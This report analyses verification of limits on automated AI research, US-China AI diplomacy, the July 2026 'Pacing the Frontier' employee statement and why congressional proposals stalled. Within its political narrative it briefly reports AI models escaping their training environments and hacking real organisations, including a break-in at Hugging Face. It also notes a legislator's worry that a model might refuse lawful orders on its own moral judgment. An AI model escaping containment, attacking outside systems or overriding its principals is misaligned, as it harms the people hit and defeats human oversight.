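A government that limits only its own companies can do without most of this technology. It can legally require a company to keep records, let inspectors in and make its staff answer questions, and it can punish those who lie. Inspectors could ask a research manager what an experiment was for, compare the answer with the code and interview the rest of the team. The Institute for Progress thinks these legal powers may already make domestic enforcement feasible.

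Even when a regulator has legal access, a company can mislabel its research, and inspectors may not understand work that the company's own staff barely follow. But a regulator with doubts can go back and ask more questions, whereas a foreign government may have to rely on a single reading from a sealed device. National regulation could also be the best setting for testing meters and AI inspectors, because the regulator could check their results against the company's records.

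### Between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China can compel the other to open a data centre, but an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation, as inspectors often do in nuclear arms control. A reliable agreement now would probably require both governments to accept large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. The Institute for Progress warns that, without better technology, pacing could in practice mean pausing.

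The two countries would also have to check sites in other countries. According to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a cloud service to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Inspectors who checked every site in China would have missed this training, so other governments would need to take part.

Intelligence agencies would have to do much of the searching for undeclared sites. They could use satellite images and infrared sensors to look for large buildings that give off a lot of heat, and intercepted messages and human sources to learn who uses them. They could also track chip sales. If records showed that a country had received a million chips but its declared sites held only 970,000, the agencies would know to look for the other 30,000, which might be in storage, broken or running a secret project.

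A country can gather intelligence on another without its permission, as countries already do to support nuclear agreements. But satellite images may show a data centre and not what it computes, and a government may refuse to publish evidence that would expose its sources. Intelligence could therefore make a simple limit on the number or location of chips fairly credible much sooner than a limit on automated research.

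### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The agreements reached so far are much narrower than a limit on AI research. The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would have to tell the other.

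By November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing plans to share testing methods as well (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Shared tests would help verification because inspectors cannot apply a capability limit until both sides measure capability in the same way. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That promise would be very hard to check from outside, since inspectors cannot tell from chip counts or power readings whether an officer made the decision.

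Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. These disputes make verification harder, because China has less reason to trust reports from American chips while the United States is trying to deny it those chips. But Baker and colleagues think reliable checks on how buyers use chips could one day replace some export bans, which would give both countries something to gain. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

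Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
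- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent checks come closest to verification, but the proposal does not specify who would carry them out or what access they would have. It also sets no limit on the pace of research. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

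Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard could spare British companies from facing stricter rules than their rivals. But waiting also delays a chance to test verification where it is easiest. A British law could give inspectors access to data centres and company records in Britain without first having to persuade the United States or China to allow the same.

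## How researchers bring the risks to legislators

Legislators and officials decide whether a government limits automated AI research, and most of them learn about this research from other people. Researchers reach them in several ways, each with a typical weakness.

| Channel | What legislators get | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Proof that many insiders share a concern | Details of what to do |
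| Private briefing | Answers to their own questions | A public record that others can check |
| Testimony | Public answers under questioning | Control over the topic, which the committee's leaders choose |
| Scientific paper | An argument with its assumptions spelled out | Draft legal language |
| Think-tank proposal | Specific tasks for specific agencies | Agreement among the people who would have to vote for it |
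| Evaluator's report | A measurement from outside the company | Evidence that the company redacted |
| Scenario exercise | A possible order of events to plan for | Reliable probabilities |

The same people often use several of these channels. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July 2026 appeal on pacing and co-wrote the September paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues. A legislator who reads both hears from some of the same people twice, so there are fewer independent judgements than warnings.

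### The July 2026 statement

Employees of frontier AI companies published their appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

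The signatories argued that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow too fast for people to understand or control. They said society might need more time, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

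A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Willison wrote about the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) reproduces a rough estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google had signed by the first evening.

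Many employees who didn't sign may not have seen the statement or may have preferred to stay out of it, so these low shares don't mean that they all disagreed. Senior staff signed in much greater numbers, including Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Mowshowitz noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing.

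Earlier letters from the industry had made smaller requests or had fewer signatories. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" (Time), but it proposed no specific action for governments. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter asking companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risk (The Hill). The 2026 statement made a request to a particular government and had about a hundred times as many signatures as the 2024 letter.

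The signatories still did not specify which tools they wanted, how fast would be too fast, what evidence would justify slowing down or who would decide. Nolan (2026) suggests in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they may have worded their request carefully because US policy was so unsettled. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was justified because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or whether it is time to act.

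Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks the signatories conceded too much. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow. He also objects that readers can take a phrase such as "emerging risks" to mean today's hacking incidents, when some signatories mean the end of humanity.

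A legislator could reasonably conclude from the statement that many well-placed people want the ability to slow down, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular policy.

### What the signatories disagreed about

About 70 signatories added public comments, which differ on nearly everything the statement leaves open. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thinks the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

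They also disagree about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thinks the risks are too serious for voluntary commitments and wants binding rules now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement conflicted, because he opposes rules that serve the largest companies and distrusts how governments might use such powerful technology.

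Several signatories worry that pacing could itself do harm. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warns that many slowdown proposals would concentrate control of AI. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks a careless attempt could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvise in a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI fears that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders cannot examine.

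Lauren Deason of Meta wrote that it needs to be much clearer what the ability to pace AI would mean. Her comment is probably the most useful to a legislator, because a bill has to define its terms. Hadfield and Clyde could both support funding for verification research but might well vote differently on a cap that took effect next year.

### How companies and the White House responded

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic linked it to its June research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough, and offered to help the government develop the tools. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

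These endorsements gave the employees' request more weight in Washington but made it harder to distinguish from company lobbying. The industry was also divided. Shortly before the statement, other companies had published an open letter in favour of open-weight models, whose pace is hard for any government to control once people have downloaded them. According to Willison, Anthropic did not sign that letter and published its own position three days later.

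The Trump administration was already intervening in AI, but its measures affected who could use finished models and did little about internal deployment. Nolan writes that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. President Trump had also ordered officials to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. They finished on time, but the White House would not comment on whether it would publish the framework, and the leading companies had not seen the details on the day of their briefing (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*).

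In late September, Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of China's president, Xi Jinping. A few days later, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports.

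The accord's signatories left open the possibility of putting these steps into law over time. The steps would help with some of the disclosure problems, but none would create a way to pace research. The vice president also used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei, who had signed both the July statement and the accord, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The summer's warnings have so far led the White House to more auditing, but not to a plan for slowing down.

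### From petition to politics

The first clear response from Congress came on 4 August, a week after the statement, when Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). He was in a good position to follow up because he co-chairs a commission on AI that House Democrats set up in December 2025 to build expertise (Office of Rep. Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025)). But his endorsement did not include a bill.

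Another reason Gottheimer gave was that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face only a week before the employees published their statement, so it is hard to tell how much influence the statement itself had. A letter to Trump that ARI (2026) posted on 30 July relied on the incident alone and called it a "warning shot". The incident gave politicians a real event to cite, whereas the statement was mostly about what might happen.

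On 3 September, five state legislators published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They are the lead sponsors of three state laws:

- Scott Wiener sponsored California's SB 53.
- Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act.
- Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen sponsored the frontier safety law in Illinois.

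The state legislators called coordinated pacing "likely the only" mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than the employees made. The employees had asked the government for help, but the legislators asked the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing framework among themselves, with independent verification, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

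Each group had a good reason to ask the other to act, but the two requests were circular. Companies that negotiate such a framework without legal protection risk an antitrust case, and subscribers sued four of them on that theory two weeks later. The state legislators wrote that they did not want a company agreement to replace government action. They did not offer a bill to make the agreement lawful, and they could not have removed the federal antitrust risk on their own.

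The Institute for Progress handled the vagueness of the original request differently. On 6 August, nine days after the employees' statement, it published 23 recommendations that begin by citing their appeal. Most have little to do with pacing directly and cover CAISI's capacity, the security of model weights, biological defences, export controls and many other measures. Recommendation 22 comes closest to what the employees asked for, because it would have the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification. Recommendation 23 would bring in other countries that have national AI institutes.

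A long list of recommendations suits legislators who disagree about the danger, because each can support some of it. A member who doubts that an intelligence explosion is possible may still want secure models and better biological defences. But a long list also makes it easy to accept the popular recommendations and leave out the difficult ones. Recommendation 21, for instance, asks Congress to ensure that companies can build data centres in the United States. If Congress adopted it and ignored the two recommendations on international cooperation, it could claim to have followed the institute's advice while adding computing power and doing nothing about the pace of AI development.

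### Hearings and briefings

A committee has usually chosen the topic before researchers testify. In April 2025 Tim Fist, who later helped lead the writing of the 23 recommendations, testified to a House science subcommittee at a hearing about the Chinese company DeepSeek (Fist, 2025). That June, a House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). A witness at such a hearing can still raise the risks of automated research, but has to fit them into a discussion about winning a race with China.

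The emphasis on leadership continued into 2026. At a hearing that January with the head of the White House science office, Representative Jay Obernolte praised CAISI's expertise and said Congress "must step up to the plate" (Obernolte, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*). His stated purpose was a competitive vision for American leadership in AI. Six months later he introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, which shows that a legislator interested in competition can also be interested in safety.

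Less formal meetings let legislators bring up whatever worries them. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Min describes a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable with AI executives and academics. One Republican asked about AI-generated pornography that uses real people's likenesses. Another worried that a model might refuse to help US forces use lethal force because it judged the action immoral. A Democrat raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, as well as AI's energy use and effects on the climate. These are all reasonable concerns, but discussing them leaves a researcher little time to explain recursive self-improvement.

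Some critics of the industry also distrust private meetings. The Senate held nine closed "insight forums" on AI in 2023. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group, concluded that the forums had been "a stalling tactic" and had moved the debate into a process dominated by companies (Kak and Myers West). About three years later, Congress still has not passed a general law on frontier AI, which supports the criticism, though senators may well have learned a lot from the forums.

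In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI has relied heavily on private briefings. In May 2025 it reported that it had met more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024, most of whom knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But the government still puts an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, and a bill has little chance of passing without the government's support.

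Researchers have influenced detailed rules most directly in the European Union. After legislators passed the AI Act in 2024, the European Commission asked 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead the drafting of the code of practice. More than 1,000 people and organisations contributed. Because the law had already passed, the experts could work on what companies should assess and report instead of arguing that a law was necessary. Expert advice became rules fastest where a law already required someone to write them, so the order of events seems to matter more here than the quality of the briefings.

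### What legislators said and what they enacted

Members of Congress talked about AI much more in the second half of 2026. By mid-September they had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found members more willing to regulate AI development but saw no quick way for them to do it. The table separates members' statements from the legal results.

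| Who | What they said or proposed | Legal result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Representative Gottheimer | Support for the July statement; mandatory rules | None |
| Sponsors of the three state laws | Companies should agree on a pacing framework | None; their existing laws do not limit the pace |
| Senators writing to the administration in August | A law to govern reviews of frontier models | None |
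| Representatives Trahan and Obernolte | The FRONTIER Act | Not passed |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | None |

The senators' August letter shows how a warning can change when politicians take it up. Lawmakers were already criticising the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). In the letter, posted by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026), the senators asked for a public and durable framework that would let companies and their customers "understand the rules of the road". They were mainly concerned about unpredictable limits on access to models. Solving that real problem would make officials' decisions fairer, but the employees had described a different problem a few weeks earlier.

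Sanders went furthest by declaring a national emergency over AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*. The article also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans thought the country should have safety guardrails for AI. So a lack of public support does not explain why Congress has passed so little, although "guardrails" can mean anything from an annual audit to a ban.

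### Proposals for a special committee

Several politicians and researchers think Congress first needs a new body to deal with AI. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, ties its case most directly to automated research. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, it describes the threat from automated research as significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee has members from the House and the Senate and deals with one subject.

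Other proposals differ in who would sit on the body and what it could do.

| Proposal | Members | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Select committee proposed by Senator Ruben Gallego | Senators | Subpoena executives and company records |
| Joint select committee proposed by the Center for American Progress | Both chambers | Whatever Congress gives it when creating it |
| Joint committee proposed by Senator Elissa Slotkin | Both chambers | Pass laws and oversee the industry |
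| Commission proposed by Zoë Baird | People from government and the private sector | Recommend solutions |

Keith (2026) reports in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that Senator Ben Ray Luján also wants a Senate panel to coordinate AI policy. Such a panel would be easier to set up because only one chamber has to agree. But it could not settle disputes between House committees over which of them handles each part of a bill.

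Slotkin (2026) compares her proposal to what Congress did for nuclear energy in the 1940s. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 and gave it the power to send bills to both chambers, which joint committees rarely have. The same members could question officials, build expertise and write the law. The danger is that a committee with that much control can grow close to the industry it oversees. Critics of the atomic energy committee eventually accused it of promoting nuclear power.

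A less encouraging precedent is the joint select committee that Congress set up in 2011 to reduce the federal deficit. Congress guaranteed a quick vote on any plan the committee approved, but the committee's 12 members, six from each party, could not agree on a plan. A special committee can remove procedural obstacles, but legislators still have to agree on what the law should do.

In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a bipartisan commission like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Baird argues that in both cases the government was organised for a world that no longer existed. A commission could draw on AI researchers directly. Baird wants it to start quickly and wants some steps, such as embedding independent reviewers, to go ahead in the meantime. The commission would still have to hand its recommendations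 to the existing committees.

A joint committee with the power to write bills seems best suited to automated AI research, because the subject falls under so many existing committees. The main drawback is the time it would take. If members spent the spring of 2027 negotiating who would sit on the committee and the rest of the year holding hearings, it might have a bill ready only a few months before March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

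### Why proposals stalled

Congressional committees guard their jurisdiction over an issue because it gives their members influence. A bill on automated AI research could involve the committees that oversee the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and the judiciary committees, which handle antitrust law. If it also covered chip exports, it would involve the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. Any of these committees can delay a bill or ask for changes. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that disputes over jurisdiction and the slow pace of legislation were holding back bipartisan efforts in late November.

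A second dispute is over whether federal policy should override state laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national policy and warned against a "fragmented patchwork" of state rules (GovCIO Media's *White House AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation, Calls for Fewer Barriers*). Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, found that the proposal gave few details and did not reconcile its competing ideas. Companies have a fair complaint if they must file similar reports in different formats in every state. But Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so overriding the states now would remove most of the binding American rules.

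This makes compromise hard. A federal bill that overrides state laws would lose the support of many people who back the laws in California, New York and Illinois, while a bill that leaves those laws in place gives the White House and some companies little reason to back it. The three main bills in Congress would all leave stronger state laws in place. Congress could instead override only the state rules that a federal law matches or exceeds, but lawyers could argue for years about which rules those are.

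Lobbying is harder to assess because much of it happens in private. Companies helped word the July statement, negotiated the September accord and have proposed federal laws, so they clearly have a strong influence on which ideas legislators consider. This does not always mean they oppose regulation. Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter quotes a view that frontier companies have good reasons to raise the alarm but also an economic incentive to do so. A company can sincerely want a rule and also benefit if smaller competitors find it harder to follow.

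The companies' critics are also divided. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans want to limit the power of large technology companies and the pace of AI. More pragmatic members of both parties want to strengthen American leadership and speed up adoption. Both coalitions can say they want an AI law, but only the first is likely to support limiting research.

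Congress also has few technical experts of its own. For more than two decades, members could ask the Office of Technology Assessment to study a new technology for them. Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues that Congress should rebuild it. The Government Accountability Office now does some of this work. Still, a legislative assistant who covers AI along with several other subjects cannot easily check a claim that research has doubled in speed. The assistant often has to ask a company, or a think tank that wants a particular policy.

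More staff would help with technical questions, but they would not settle who writes the bill or what happens to state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress (Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026)).

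## What makes a warning credible and usable to legislators

A legislative assistant who cannot check a claim about automated research still has to decide whether to read it, how much to believe it and what to tell the legislator. Political scientists and economists have run experiments on how officials respond to evidence. Only one of the main experiments was about AI, and none was about an unprecedented danger.

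### Stories and facts

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six messages at random. Each message contained a story about AI, expert information or only background on the think tank, and emphasised either technological competition or ethics. They measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the background message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, so they concluded that stories were just as effective as expert information.

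*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) used stories including one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Legislators showed as much interest in ethics as in competition, regardless of party. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, as did legislatures with more staff and resources.

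These are relative increases, so they may be small in absolute terms. If 3% of offices had responded to the background message, a 34% increase would have brought the figure to about 4%. A click also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The same limit applies to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*, which describes five randomised trials on substance use. Each involved between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators already active on the subject.

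Researchers who warn about automated research can use stories too, but they have no equivalent of Williams's arrest, because no intelligence explosion has happened. The break-in at Hugging Face is a true story about containment. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who vividly describes weakening oversight: on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Neither story is evidence that AI progress will run out of control, so a researcher who tells one should say which claim it supports.

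### When information changes policy

The best evidence that research can change what governments do comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 mayors at a national convention and randomly chose 881 of them to invite to a 45-minute session. A local instructor presented trials showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and the mayors took home a short brief.

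About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of those in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised the share using reminders by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), with a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. Inviting 100 mayors therefore led to roughly four more municipalities using reminders (0.38 × 10.3).

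That is a sizeable effect for a short talk, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The letters were cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, and mayors could order them without a vote in a national legislature. Mayors also trusted the organisation that hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation presented without evidence would have worked as well.

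Some requests about automated research resemble the letters more than others. The Institute for Progress's budget request for CAISI, for example, specifies what Congress should do and how much it should spend. With a request to "prepare for recursive self-improvement", the legislator has to invent the policy. The Brazilian result is a reason to make requests specific, but it is weak evidence about the chances of a limit on research, which would be costly and contested. The mayors could also look at trials of the policy, whereas nobody has tried out a limit on automated research.

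### How officials read uncertainty

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Respondents estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw new results that were better or worse than they had expected, and then estimated again. The new results came with a wide margin of error, a narrow one or none.

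Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but they began with higher expectations and were more certain of them. All three groups surveyed reacted more to good news than to bad and paid too little attention to the margin of error. Together, these habits could make respondents' 95% range 31% narrower than the evidence justified.

An example shows why the margin of error matters. The standard rule for combining an old belief with new evidence is

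new belief = old belief + k × (new estimate − old belief)

k = old variance ÷ (old variance + variance of the new estimate)

Suppose an assistant estimates that the pace of AI progress has not changed (a factor of 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5. A report then estimates a factor of 2. If the report's standard deviation is 0.25, the assistant should move 80% of the way to the report's estimate, to 1.8. If the report's standard deviation is 1, the assistant should move only 20% of the way, to 1.2. Someone who ignores the margin of error might move to 1.5 in both cases, which is too little in the first and too much in the second.

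Presenting uncertainty differently can reduce the problem. Respondents paid more attention to precision when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. In a separate exercise about temperatures, people also responded more to the information when it included the range containing the middle half of the values. A forecast about automated research has no meaningful sample size, but its author can give a best guess, a range with a 50% chance of containing the true value, and a wider range that allows for surprises.

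The finding about good news is harder to apply to AI. If it held, legislators would react less to a warning than to an equally well-supported reassurance. However, Hjort and colleagues found no such bias in an experiment on the beliefs of 764 Brazilian officials. About a quarter of those officials did not change their estimates at all. Both experiments concerned the benefits of social programmes, and officials may treat news of a danger differently.

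### Reporting disagreement

Legislators often hear only that experts disagree about automated research, which doesn't help them choose a policy. Knowing why experts disagree is more useful. Toner and colleagues describe a closed-door workshop in July 2025 where participants repeatedly misunderstood each other because they expected automation to proceed in different ways. The table lists the four views that the organisers identified. Some of the signs in the last column come from the organisers, and others are simple inferences.

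| Picture | What happens | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does a growing share of research, and obstacles soon give way | Each new type of task takes less time to automate than the last |
| Fizzle | AI does a growing share, but the gains are too small to sustain acceleration | Automation rises while algorithmic progress slows |
| Fixed bottleneck | AI speeds up some tasks, and the others limit overall progress | Staff spend more and more of their time on the same few tasks |
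| Expanding work | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | Companies keep creating research jobs that did not exist before |

Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle in advance whether AI progress will be fast or slow, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view. For example, when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed poor software and expected a fix soon. Rapid automation of coding may likewise mean that everything else will follow, or only that coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

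Some evidence would still be more informative than the rest. The workshop's participants ranked research tasks from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, up to setting strategy. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and progress there might become visible only shortly before full automation. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next, and how much data a model needs to learn work outside AI research. If it needs a lot, large effects elsewhere would come later than automation inside the companies, which would give legislators time to respond.

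A useful summary would therefore begin with the agreement that an explosion is possible and worth preparing for. The writer would then state each side's main assumption and ask each side to name, in advance, a result that would change its mind.

Interviews can show how common a view is, but the figures should be quoted carefully. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 researchers in 2025 and interviewed 25. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left them, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and recommendations. The abstract reports that 20 of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Bodkin and colleagues read a chart in the paper as showing that 14 of the 25 considered it a serious or primary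 risk. A legislator could therefore hear "80% of leading researchers" or "56%" from the same interviews. Neither figure describes the whole field, because the sample was small and not random.

The interviews also suggest that worried and sceptical researchers are often the same people. Sixteen of the 25 participants expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as a shortage of computing power. If 20 ranked the risk among the most severe, at least 11 held both views (20 + 16 − 25). With the lower count of 14, at least five held both. A hearing with one "believer" and one "sceptic" would miss researchers who are both worried and sceptical.

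Views differed most between researchers at frontier companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated research, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. Company staff have seen firsthand how earlier objections failed, but people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to take those jobs. Academics may be less caught up in the excitement, though one said that anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks seeming "a bit of a crackpot". Because each group could be biased in a different way, Field and colleagues sensibly recommend including both in policy discussions.

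### A vague warning, rewritten

A typical warning is "AI may soon improve itself faster than society can adapt, so policymakers must act before it is too late." Nobody could show that this was wrong, and a legislator could claim to have followed it by holding a single meeting. The table shows a version that people can check and use. Its probabilities are examples, not published estimates.

| Part | Rewritten warning |
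|---|---|
| Claim and probability | There is a 30% chance (plausible range 10% to 50%) that AI progress at a US company will become at least four times as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 |
| Time range | Between January 2027 and December 2028 |
| Observable sign | Outside evaluators find that AI leads more than half of a company's research while people check a falling share of its output |
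| Requested action | By June 2027, Congress gives CAISI at least $84 million a year and requires confidential quarterly reports on both figures; if the sign appears, the responsible committees hold a hearing within 30 days |
| What would lower the estimate | If the sign has not appeared by the end of 2027, the chance falls to 15% |

The sign has two parts because the first could arrive soon without much danger. If the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads keeps rising as fast as it did between February and August, it will pass half in early 2027. One participant told Field and colleagues that reaching a threshold of this kind might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". A hearing is a proportionate response to such a sign, but an automatic halt would not be.

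A warning sign also has to stay measurable. Several of the researchers interviewed in 2025 wanted to watch for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, but by spring 2026 METR's measurements had become less reliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. Other suggestions have lasted better. One student proposed watching for an AI system that invents a new way of refining models after their main training and shows that the method works on a model with about 30 billion parameters, which would test the system's ideas as well as its coding.

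Bodkin and colleagues point out that companies don't say how they would respond to what they measure. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but neither has said what values would lead it to limit the work.

A stated probability also helps a legislator to judge the request. Suppose an action does good only if the acceleration happens. It is then worth its cost if it would prevent harm worth more than

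cost ÷ probability

The proposed CAISI budget would cost $168 million over two years. The next table compares that with a hypothetical research limit that would cost the economy $100 billion.

| Chance of the acceleration | Harm the CAISI budget must prevent | Harm the limit must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $1 trillion |
| 30% | $560 million | $333 billion |
| 50% | $336 million | $200 billion |

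A legislator who accepts that the harm could be very large can support the budget without settling whether the chance of that harm is 10% or 50%. For the limit, the difference between those two estimates changes the required benefit by $800 billion, so better evidence matters much more before the vote on the limit.

### Evidence from people with a stake

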